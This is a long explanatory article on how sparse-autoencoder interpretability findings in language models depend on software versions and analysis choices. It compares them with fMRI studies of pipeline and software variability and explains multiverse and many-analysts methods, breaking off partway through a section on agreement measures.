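# How much interpretability findings depend on software versions and analysis choices

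## What is a sparse-dictionary finding, and where do choices enter it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers look for internal quantities that track a concept, such as legal language or Arabic script, and then test whether those quantities affect the network's behaviour. Since about 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse dictionary, a second, much simpler network that splits the first network's internal activity into separate pieces, only a few of which are active at any moment. A typical finding is that one piece is active on legal text and that removing it lowers the probability of legal words. Producing such a finding involves many decisions about software, data, training and measurement, many of which another competent researcher would have made differently. How much the finding depends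 on those decisions is an empirical question, and most of the measurements on language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Activations, the residual stream and the dictionary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each place in the network, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, the activation that passes from layer to layer has 768 numbers.

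GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block computes something from its input and adds the result to that input instead of overwriting it. The activation after a given layer therefore equals the token's starting values plus everything the blocks up to that layer have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum is called the residual stream.

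The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one MLP neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature a direction, a particular combination of many numbers. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles them out.

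Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of sparse dictionary, to recover such directions from the activations alone. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder computes a score for every entry, or latent, in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The result is z, the list of firing strengths. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the firing latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. The number of latents, called the dictionary's width, is usually several times the dimension of x.

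In the original version, training adjusts all the weights to lower the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many millions of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the firing strengths times a coefficient λ, and it pushes the dictionary towards using few latents. Ideally one would penalise the number of latents that fire (its average per token is called L0), but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the sum of strengths stands in for it. The substitute has a loophole. A dictionary could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would cut the penalty without making anything sparser, and so developers usually fix the length of each direction at one.

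No value of λ is the correct one. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high λ loses information from the activation, and a low λ leaves so many latents firing that they become harder to interpret. The choice of σ matters too. Four versions are common:

- ReLU lets a latent fire whenever its score is above zero.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the others to zero.
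- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, k per token on average, so that one token may use more latents than another; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold and passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold.

TopK and BatchTopK need no λ, but somebody still has to choose k.

This training objective has no term for meaning or for what the model does next. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in how the network works. A study therefore has to do more than train a dictionary.

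### One finding, from loading the model to removing the latent

Joseph Bloom trained a dictionary on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, shows latent 1414 of this dictionary with the label "references to legal matters and laws". Suppose a researcher wants to establish the finding quoted at the beginning for this latent.

To load the model, she first has to pick a library and a loading option. Some libraries process the model's weights by default, changing them in a way that preserves its predictions but may alter its internal activations. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the documentation of a popular library for working with SAEs, warns that this default may break a dictionary, because developers trained most dictionaries on activations from models with unprocessed weights.

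Next she collects activations, and must choose a place in the network, a body of text and a context length. Bloom's dictionary uses the residual stream at the input to block 4 (the fifth block, since numbering starts at zero). The text comes from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in stretches of 128 tokens. A dictionary fitted to such short stretches may not suit activations from a forty-page contract.

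Then she trains a dictionary or downloads one. To train one, she must choose a width, a sparsity setting, a learning rate, an amount of data and a random seed, and a different seed can produce a partly different set of latents. If she downloads one, someone else has already made these choices. The model card *GPT2 Small SAEs* lists an expansion factor of 32 (24,576 latents for 768 numbers), a sparsity coefficient of 0.00008, a learning rate of 0.0004 and 300 million tokens. It also lists "ghost gradients", a technique for preventing latents that never fire. Bloom's announcement, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, includes a later correction saying that an error in the code kept ghost gradients from working as intended. The downloadable dictionaries were trained with this error, but Bloom tested its effects and judged the dictionaries still quite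 good.

The fourth step is to pick one latent out of 24,576, either by searching the existing labels or by ranking the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for dictionaries, compares each latent's average strength on texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and keeps the latents with the largest difference. The ranking depends on which texts count as legal. Latent 1414 fires on only 0.021% of tokens, roughly one in 4,800, so it may well be one of several that respond to law. Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of split with Arabic script, where one latent failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" and a different latent fired in exactly those places.

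The fifth step is labelling, which can be done by two methods that Shu and colleagues call input-based and output-based. In the input-based method, the researcher gathers the passages on which the latent fires most strongly and summarises them, now usually with a language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the label above, and GPT-4o mini produced a nearly identical one, "references to legal regulations or laws". In the output-based method, the researcher projects the latent's direction onto the model's output vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. For latent 1414 these include "enforcement", "governing", "prohibiting", "enacted", "breakers" and "abiding". Most of these come after "law" or "laws" in English, as in law enforcement, lawbreakers and law-abiding. A narrower label would therefore also fit, because the latent may mark the word "law" and help predict what follows it rather than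 detect legal prose. The agreement between the two automatic labels doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

Sixth, she scores the label. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, a language model receives the label and a set of test passages and predicts which of them make the latent fire; its accuracy is the score. She must choose the judge, the passages and the strength that counts as firing. The choice of strength can matter a good deal even when the judge isn't a language model. Bricken and colleagues, for example, used a statistical test for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their latent fired. Its share was 25% among the weakest firings and 98% above a strength of 5, so reporting only strong firings would make the latent look like a nearly perfect detector rather than a decent one.

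The last step is the intervention, which is needed to support the second half of the finding. The tokens that Neuronpedia lists as promoted come from a projection of the latent's direction, and Bricken and colleagues explain why such projections can overstate an effect. For instance, the weights may be too small to matter, or the latent may fire only where other features already make those tokens very unlikely. They therefore set the Arabic latent to zero while the model ran. In the example they discuss, the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, and its prediction of a full stop, which other scripts share, got better. The legal latent would need the same test.

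Setting a latent to zero involves a further choice, because x̂ never equals x exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one common procedure, which keeps the error e = x − x̂ and adds it back. If the latent has strength z_i and direction d_i, the model then continues from

x̂ − z_i d_i + e = x − z_i d_i

so that precisely one latent's contribution disappears. SAELens also allows the user to leave the error out. The model then continues from x̂ − z_i d_i, and a comparison with the untouched model mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. (A comparison with a run on x̂ avoids the mixture, though the model in both runs is then a slightly damaged one.) The researcher must also decide whether to substitute zero or the latent's average value, on which tokens to do so, and which words count as legal when she measures the drop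 in probability.

A specification is a complete set of such choices, from loading the model to stating the conclusion. Seven steps with two defensible options each would give 2⁷ = 128 specifications, and the real number is far larger. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability methods vary a lot with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that studies often underreport their reproducibility.

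### Reproducibility, robustness and validity

Asking whether a finding holds up combines several questions. Psychologists had to separate them in the 2010s, when many well-known results in their field failed on repetition. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) calls a finding reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and robust if a different analysis of the same data does. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (Center for Open Science, 2025) adds that the alternative analyses have to be justifiable. In both accounts, replicability requires new data. Validity is a separate question of whether the measurements capture what they are supposed to capture and whether the interpretation fits the evidence.

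Reproducibility is harder to achieve than it sounds. Nosek and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 232 psychological findings that recovered only 70% of them, some only after departing from the analysis described in the original papers. A reproduction can fail because code or settings are missing, or because the rerun gives a different number. To reproduce the result for latent 1414, a researcher would use the same model files, dictionary and library version, and should get the same firing strengths.

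A finding is robust, and not just reproducible, if the researcher still reaches the same conclusion after changing the labelling model, moving the firing threshold or training a new dictionary from another seed. It is easy to mistake the seed for a matter of reproducibility alone, because fixing it makes a training run easier to reproduce. But no seed is more correct than another, so a conclusion that holds for only one seed is fragile, even if the code reproduces it every time.

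The Center's definition covers only "justifiable" alternatives. If a dictionary needs unprocessed activations and someone gives it processed ones, a different result shows only that the set-up was wrong. Judging which alternatives are reasonable takes knowledge of the method, and two researchers may disagree. Fragility does not prove a finding wrong, as Nosek and colleagues note, but it is a reason to doubt that the finding will hold on new data.

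A result can also be reproducible and robust and still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a team might find that the labels of its latents score well and conclude that its dictionary has uncovered concepts the language model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that inference on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained dictionaries on the ordinary models and on copies that had learned nothing, because their weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. On one of the models, this result held across several dictionary widths and two levels of sparsity. The team could therefore get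 a high score every time it reran its code or varied its settings and still have no evidence that the concepts came from training.

The result has limits. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated the two in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents from the random copies tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, whereas in the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. The team's conclusion may therefore be true, but its evidence has no bearing on it. The comparison with an untrained model revealed this, which no amount of rerunning would have done. Chanin similarly argues that a benchmark could be an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents, and pass every consistency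 test while measuring the wrong thing.

Robustness checks are therefore limited in what they can show, but they can be applied to almost any finding. For sparse dictionaries, there are five kinds of choices to vary: the software release used to load and run the model; the preprocessing of weights and activations before they reach the dictionary; the random seed; the training settings, especially sparsity and width; and the scoring procedure.

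## What happened when brain-imaging researchers ran the same scans through different software?

Brain-imaging researchers faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did. They also run their data through many software steps before reporting a finding, and since at least 2012 they have measured how much findings change when the software changes.

Most of this work concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. While a volunteer performs a task, the scanner records a signal from each small cube of the brain, called a voxel, every two or three seconds. Software then corrects for head movement, aligns each brain with a standard template and blurs the images slightly to reduce noise. Next, it predicts the signal from a voxel that responds to the task and estimates how well each voxel's recording fits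 that prediction. It then combines the results from all the volunteers into a statistic map, which gives the strength of the evidence that each voxel responds to the task. To decide which regions are "active", researchers usually keep the voxels above a cut-off, join neighbouring ones into clusters, and discard clusters so small that they could easily arise by chance. The remaining clusters are the coloured patches in published brain images.

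### Three studies in three packages

Three free packages, AFNI, FSL and SPM, account for an estimated 80% of published fMRI results. They follow the same general procedure, so one would expect them to produce similar maps. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2019), in *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results*, tested this on three published studies with public data:

- In the balloon study, 16 adults pumped up a simulated balloon for money and had to decide when to stop before it burst.
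- In the false-belief study, young adults listened to stories about people with outdated beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Suitable data were available for 21 of them.
- In the eye-movement study, children, adolescents and adults had to look away from a target on a screen, sometimes for a reward. Data were available for 17 of the 30 participants.

The team rebuilt each original analysis in every package, except that FSL could not run the group analysis for the eye-movement study. Because they made the steps as similar as they could and chose studies with strong effects, they describe their results as, at best, an optimistic view of how much the packages differ.

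They used two main measures of similarity. The correlation between two statistic maps compares them before anyone applies a cut-off. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap afterwards:

Dice = |A ∩ B| / ½(|A| + |B|)

Here A and B are the sets of voxels that count as active in two packages. The coefficient is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no voxels. Suppose one package marks 100 voxels and another marks 300, including all of the first 100. The coefficient is 100/200 = 0.5, so a middling value doesn't necessarily mean that the two packages found activity in different places.

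In the balloon study, the average Dice coefficient between packages was only 0.379, and the correlations between their whole maps ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. At some voxels, the test statistics from two packages differed by more than 4, which is enough to turn no evidence into strong evidence. All three packages still showed increases in the regions the original study had reported, such as the anterior insula, but they differed more on decreases. The original study had reported a decrease in the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, but the FSL and SPM analyses showed it only on the left.

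The packages agreed better at a coarse level. Bowring and colleagues compared each map with Neurosynth, a database that links patterns of activation to terms from the literature. For each study, the best-matching term was the same in every package: "anterior insula" for the balloon study, "medial prefrontal" for false beliefs and "visual" for eye movements. They conclude that strong effects tend to persist across packages but very weak ones may not.

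Part of the disagreement probably came from how each package determines which voxels belong to the brain. For the balloon study, SPM kept 175,269 voxels and FSL kept 251,517. FSL could therefore detect an effect near the edge of the brain in voxels that SPM had excluded.

Some of the disagreement between packages also came from the team's own mistakes. In *Erratum*, Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2020) reported errors in five of their 14 analyses. In three AFNI analyses, they had passed the wrong type of image to the group stage. In two FSL analyses of the false-belief study, they had compared the questions that followed the stories instead of the stories themselves. They had originally called it striking that AFNI and FSL gave decreases in completely different regions in this study. After the correction, FSL gave no decreases, and the average overlap (Dice coefficient) for increases rose from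 0.512 to 0.707. In the eye-movement study, however, the overlap between AFNI and SPM fell from 0.684 to 0.545. (One of the erratum's replacement passages still gives 0.684.) Across all the studies, the corrected Dice coefficients range from 0 to 0.769.

The main conclusion about weak effects still held. But the results of a software comparison also reflect mistakes by the people running the packages, and these mistakes can make the packages look more or less alike than they are.

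### Which steps cause the differences

In *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results*, Bowring, Nichols and Maumet (2021) investigated which processing stages make two packages' results differ, since comparing the finished maps doesn't reveal this. They ran the same three datasets through 59 pipelines, many of them hybrids of two packages. They started from one package's complete pipeline and swapped one stage at a time, so any difference between the results of consecutive pipelines had to come from the swapped stage.

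The stage that mattered most differed between datasets. In the balloon study, it was the model of how the blood signal responds to events. Replacing another package's version with FSL's removed a large cluster in the anterior cingulate, and the maps from before and after the change had an overlap below 0.35. The same change had almost no effect in the false-belief study, where the maps correlated at 0.99 and the increases overlapped at 0.94. Among the modelling stages, the treatment of noise made the largest difference in that study, though every correlation and overlap stayed above 0.8. The group analysis made the largest difference in the eye-movement study. Removing slow drifts in the signal was the only stage that made little difference in every study.

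The team offers some likely reasons. One is that the balloon analysis had overlapping predictors, and the packages use different rules to decide which predictor gets credit for the overlap. The false-belief analysis had no such step. If this is right, nobody can draw up a general list of harmless settings, because a setting that is harmless for one dataset may determine the result for another.

The hybrids also showed how a cut-off magnifies small differences. Two false-belief pipelines that differed only in preprocessing produced statistic maps with a correlation of 0.93, but their Dice coefficient for decreases was 0 because one pipeline gave two clusters and the other gave none. Clusters below a required size are discarded, so a slight difference in size can determine whether a finding is reported. Bowring and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers always share the maps from before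 the cut-off. When they combined these maps from all 26 false-belief pipelines into a consensus, no decrease remained.

### Thousands of pipelines and seventy teams

Even within one package, researchers have many settings to choose from. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) analyzed a single experiment in which 13 people had to respond to a signal unless a stop signal followed. He listed ten analysis steps that published studies handle differently, with two to four options for each. Combining these options in every possible way gave 6,912 pipelines, with nearly all steps run in SPM. He then applied five methods of correcting for the large number of voxels to each pipeline, which produced 34,560 maps of active regions.

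No voxel was active in all the maps, but 90.3% of the brain's voxels were active in some. The active share of the brain ranged from 0% to 26.3% across maps. Much of this variation depended on the correction method. All five methods had a nominal error rate of 5%, though they defined the error differently. The median active share was 12.8% with the most lenient method and 0.16% with the strictest.

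These figures make the experiment look more fragile than it was. If the strictest method leaves almost nothing active, few voxels can pass every test. Some of the pipelines are also hard to defend. For example, a quarter of all the pipelines included no head-movement terms in the statistical model. Published studies sometimes leave these out, but that doesn't make the omission justifiable, and a robust result only has to hold across justifiable choices.

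The results look more consistent under a less demanding criterion. In the right superior temporal gyrus, the most consistent voxel was active in 93% of the maps. The figure was 77% in the right inferior frontal gyrus, which earlier research had linked to stopping an action. Carp judged that his results largely upheld the original study, but the exact position and strength of the activity varied. Within the right inferior frontal gyrus, the strongest point fell in 223 different places, depending on the pipeline. It is therefore much safer to claim that this region takes part in stopping than to make a claim about a particular spot inside it.

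Carp was more worried that researchers could use this freedom to pick a pipeline that gave the result they wanted, whether that was activity in almost any brain region or a null result. He stressed that flexibility produces extra false findings only when researchers leave out unfavourable analyses. He knew of no evidence that fMRI researchers did this, but studies of clinical trials had found such selective reporting. It can also happen unintentionally, for example when a researcher adjusts the settings until a new result matches earlier ones.

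Carp generated his pipelines by computer, so they may not resemble the ones experts would choose. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) instead had 70 independent teams analyze the same fMRI data from 108 people making risky decisions. Each team gave yes-or-no answers to nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region responded to some aspect of the task. No two teams chose the same workflow, and their answers differed considerably even when their underlying statistic maps were highly correlated. This can happen because a yes-or-no answer depends on whether a result falls just above or just below a threshold, as Bowring and colleagues' two false-belief pipelines show.

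Germani, Fromont and colleagues describe the root causes of analytical variability as an open question. In June 2025, in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, they released the results of 24 typical pipelines for 1,080 people, including results for 1,000 groups of 50. Changing the software does not always overturn a result. As its title indicates, *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* documents a case in which findings held up using EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp.

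### New releases and operating systems

Updating software is a more routine change than switching packages or deliberately choosing different settings. FreeSurfer measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex from anatomical scans. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, processed 30 people's scans with three FreeSurfer releases and on several computers.

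Volumes measured with release 5.0.0 differed from those measured with releases 4.3.1 and 4.5.0 by 8.8% on average, and thickness differed by 2.8%. The average volume difference ranged from 1.3% to 64% across individual structures. About half of the volume differences and nearly half of the thickness differences were statistically significant. The two earlier releases did not differ significantly from each other. The team thinks the most likely causes are changes, mentioned in the 5.0.0 release notes, to how the software corrects uneven image brightness and removes the skull from the image.

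Moving from a Macintosh to a Hewlett-Packard workstation, or from one major version of the Mac operating system to the next, also changed the results, by roughly half as much. Repeated runs on the same machine with the same software gave identical results, so a laboratory that only reran its own analysis that way would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The changes are large enough to matter for medical research. One earlier study found that Alzheimer's disease alters the volume of the parahippocampal gyrus by 14% on the left and 28% on the right. Changing the FreeSurfer release altered the measured volume of the same structure by 13% and 11%. Processing patients before an update and healthy volunteers after it could badly distort the comparison. Gronenschild and colleagues advise against a major update during a study unless the researchers rerun everything, and they ask authors to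 report the release, operating system and workstation type. They also note that a difference between releases doesn't show which one is more accurate. Finding out would take measurements by hand or from tissue samples.

An operating system can affect the result because programs often use its basic mathematical functions. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, ran the same copy of FSL on two Linux systems, whose mathematical libraries dated from 2006 and 2013. Some results, such as the sine of 0.042260922, differ between the two libraries in the last binary digit.

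The effect of such a tiny difference depends on the analysis. When the team used FSL to separate brain from non-brain tissue, the results on the two systems were identical. When they classified the tissue of the cortex, the results differed for all 150 people, but the average overlap was 0.9997. A longer analysis, which outlines 15 structures deep in the brain, was less stable. Only 12.7% of its outlines were identical. Most of the others overlapped at around 0.99, but the lowest value was 0.59. For one person's scan, the team logged the first 53 million calls to the mathematical library. The two runs matched for about 43 million calls, until a cosine came out differently. Fewer than a million calls later, the program was carrying out a different sequence of operations on each system. This is plausibly because the program rounds some numbers to decide how many times to repeat a step, so a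 tiny difference can add or remove a repetition.

One of their tests, independent component analysis, somewhat resembles training a sparse dictionary. It splits an fMRI recording into a limited number of components and starts from random values. When the team let the seed vary, results from the two operating systems differed about as much as results from two runs on the same system. Fixing the seed removed the variation between runs, but the components still differed between systems for 12 of 37 people. For two of them, the number of components also changed, from 47 to 48 and from 55 to 57. In all 12 cases, the correction for head movement had also differed between systems. These differences were less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre in position and less than a tenth of a degree in rotation, but a later step that rescales the image intensities amplified them.

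Researchers can avoid such differences by packaging the software with everything it depends on and running the same package everywhere. Glatard and colleagues regard this as a workaround, because two packages built on different systems may still produce different results. They would prefer developers to use more precise numbers in the sensitive parts of a program and test how small disturbances affect it.

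How much these software differences matter depends on the claim a study makes. In *A very simple, re-executable neuroimaging publication*, volumes measured on different operating systems correlated at between 0.918 and 1.000, but the percentage differences were large for some structures. Changing the operating system might therefore have little effect on a study that ranks people by the size of a structure, but could make the sizes themselves substantially wrong in a study that reports them.

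### When the packages agree and are wrong

A result that appears in every package can still be wrong. For *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson took scans of people resting in the scanner, analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, and ran about 3 million group analyses. Because there was no task, any active cluster was a false positive, and no more than 5% of the analyses should have produced one. An earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reported error rates of up to 60% for clusters. The problem affected SPM, FSL and AFNI.

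The packages produced too many false positives mainly because they shared two assumptions, although some accounts blame a software bug. Nearby voxels have similar noise, and the packages had to model how this similarity fades with distance to calculate how large a cluster could arise by chance. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that the standard theory assumes that the similarity follows a bell-shaped curve and that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. In real scans, the similarity extends further and the smoothness varies, so chance produces larger clusters than the theory predicts. SPM and FSL calculated their cluster-size limits from a formula and AFNI used simulations, but AFNI's simulated noise followed the same bell-shaped curve. Checking an SPM cluster in the other two packages would therefore have repeated the error.

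Error rates depended on the cut-off for including a voxel in a cluster. They were very high with a lenient cut-off (p = 0.01) and much lower with a stricter one (p = 0.001). Tests of single voxels were conservative. The team also tried a permutation test, which needs neither assumption because it reshuffles the data many times to see how large chance clusters become. Its error rate stayed at 5% in comparisons of two groups, but not always in tests of a single group.

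Critics objected that the invented tasks were unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues used more realistic tasks in the 2018 study, and the error rates did not fall. There was also a dispute about the consequences for earlier research, which the original article had overstated. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) limited the claim to "a number of" studies and to weakly significant results in *Errata for Cluster failure*. They later estimated that at least 10% of some 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the lenient cut-off.

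Shared assumptions also cause problems when merging the results of many pipelines. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* presents methods for merging them and applies these to maps from 55 of the 70 teams. The methods assume that every pipeline is correct. They can average out differences between pipelines, but an error that most pipelines share would become part of the consensus.

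### How far the comparison carries to neural networks

None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for language models, because many of the fMRI steps deal with problems that neural networks don't have, such as head movement, signal drift, differences in brain shape and the delay in the blood response. A researcher can read an activation directly from the computation and can usually reproduce it exactly with the same weights, input and software environment. Small differences like those Glatard and colleagues traced can still arise between machines, because neural networks run on rounded numbers. Interpretability researchers can also get more data easily. If an effect looks weak, they can run another million tokens through the model, whereas Bowring and colleagues had between 16 and 21 people per study.

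An interpretability researcher can also intervene on the model. If two dictionaries contain different candidate latents for legal language, she can remove each one in turn and compare the effects on the same text, as often as she likes. An fMRI researcher can't rerun a volunteer's decision with one region's activity removed. Intervening requires analysis choices too, but it lets the interpretability researcher check more than whether two analyses agree.

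In another respect, dictionaries are harder to compare than brain scans. Once the scans are aligned, a voxel in an AFNI map has a counterpart at the same place in the SPM map. The latents in two separately trained dictionaries don't line up this way, so a researcher first has to decide which ones to pair, as Glatard and colleagues had to do with their components. Some latents may have no counterpart.

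Both fields also lack known correct answers to check results against. Bowring and colleagues decline to say which package is best because they have no gold standard, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features. The problem may be worse for models, because it isn't clear that a model's activations have only one correct breakdown into features, while whether blood oxygen rises in a region during a task is at least a definite question.

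Researchers can still create test cases where they know part of the answer. Eklund and colleagues did this with scans of people at rest, and Heap and colleagues' models with random weights serve a similar purpose for dictionaries. The parallel is imperfect because a random network still passes on information about its input. A latent that responds to a particular word in such a network may be detecting something real that the network did not learn.

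## How do multiverse and many-analysts studies measure dependence on choices?

In a multiverse analysis, such as Carp's thousands of pipelines, one group of researchers lists the reasonable ways to analyse a dataset and runs all of them. In a many-analysts study, such as the one with 70 brain-imaging teams, independent teams answer the same question from the same data, each with its own methods. Psychologists developed much of the method for both designs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) has since applied multiverse analysis to circuits, the internal connections a language model supposedly uses to carry out a task.

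### Running every reasonable analysis

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, gave the method its name. Their example was a pair of published surveys, of 275 and 502 women, on whether fertility affects religiosity and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile time of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen et al. reanalysed the data in four steps:

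1. They listed the decisions needed to get from the raw answers to a result. There were five, including which days of the cycle count as fertile, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.
2. They listed the reasonable options for each decision, taking them where possible from the original researchers' other papers. For the first survey, the five decisions had 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 options.
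3. They combined the options in every possible way, which gave 180 combinations, and removed 60 that contradicted themselves. An example is using a woman's reported cycle length for one step and a length computed from her dates for another.
4. They ran the original statistical test on each of the remaining 120 datasets and reported all the p-values.

The original analysis of the first survey gave p = 0.012 for religiosity, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second survey, which was meant to replicate the first, 88 of the 210 combinations did.

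The full set of results also shows which decisions matter. For social attitudes in the second survey, about half the combinations gave a significant result, and the outcome depended heavily on one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". The result was almost always significant when women who chose it counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this decision and cut the first survey's 120 combinations to 40. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse, and they regard it as a better response to fragile results than more reanalysis. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, stops them from picking a favourable combination afterwards but doesn't show what the other combinations would have given.

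A plain list of hundreds of results is hard to read, so *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a row of points. A grid under the plot has one row for each option, with marks showing which options produced each estimate. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably pushes the estimate up or down.

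"Specification curve analysis" tested the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, as the claim predicts, but only 37 were statistically significant in that direction.

### What counts as a defensible option

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications it includes. Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another one. Including both log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), for example, would be pointless. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, suggests asking whether a researcher could defend the analysis to peer reviewers if it were the only one in the paper. It applies this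 test to whole specifications, because two options that are fine separately may not work together.

Researchers can find candidate analysis options by reviewing the literature, asking a panel of experts or inviting many teams to propose an analysis. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. Using published options protects a study from the charge that its author invented odd settings to create disagreement, but a common option can still be bad, as when some of Carp's pipelines omitted head-movement terms. Short and colleagues therefore also describe checks on the data, such as requiring each specification to reach a minimum signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers must also choose the thresholds for these checks.

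### Giving one question to many teams

The organisers of a many-analysts study don't have to list the options themselves. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), the best-known example outside brain imaging, examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The organisers supplied data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, with skin tone rated from photographs on a five-point scale.

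Twenty-nine teams, with a total of 61 analysts, completed the project. Each team first chose a method and analysed the data alone. The teams then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own analysis before submitting a final one. These comments should, if anything, have made the analyses more alike. After the final submissions, the teams discussed all the results together.

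The teams' final odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect in this direction, and the other nine found none in either direction. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, such as the player's position or height. Differences in the teams' expertise, prior beliefs and ratings from other analysts did not account for the spread in estimates.

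The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two highest were extremely imprecise (the 95% interval around 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66). The split between 20 and 9 also depends partly on the significance threshold. Two teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.28, but one team's interval (1.04 to 1.57) excluded "no effect" and the other's (0.77 to 2.13) included it.

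A many-analysts study shows which analyses experts choose, while a list of options drawn up by one group may not reflect those choices. It is worse than a multiverse at showing why results differ, because teams differ in many choices at once. Teams that used logistic models had a median odds ratio of 1.34, against 1.21 for teams that used linear models, but these teams also differed in their control variables and in how they handled repeated encounters between the same players and referees. In a multiverse, researchers can change one choice and hold the rest constant.

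### Measures of agreement

The right measure depends on whether each specification produces a set, a category or a number.

For sets, such as the latents that two analyses select as relevant to law, a common measure is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two analyses each select ten latents and share five, J = 5/15 = 0.33. The Dice coefficient from the brain-imaging studies would be 0.5 for the same sets, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, but Dice can be converted with J = Dice / (2 − Dice). With more than two specifications, researchers usually average J over all pairs. Large sets overlap more by chance, so the average needs a baseline. For two random selections from a dictionary of 1,000 latents, J is about 0.05 if each contains 100 latents and about 0.33 if each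 contains 500.

For categories, Mahale uses the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that give conclusion c, and the sum runs over all conclusions. The fraction is the share of pairs of specifications that give the same conclusion. A simpler measure is the modal share, max(n_c)/N, which is the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion.

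Suppose ten specifications locate a behaviour in a language model. Six give "early layers", three give "late layers" and one gives "middle layers". Then

F = 1 − (6·5 + 3·2 + 1·0) / (10·9) = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6
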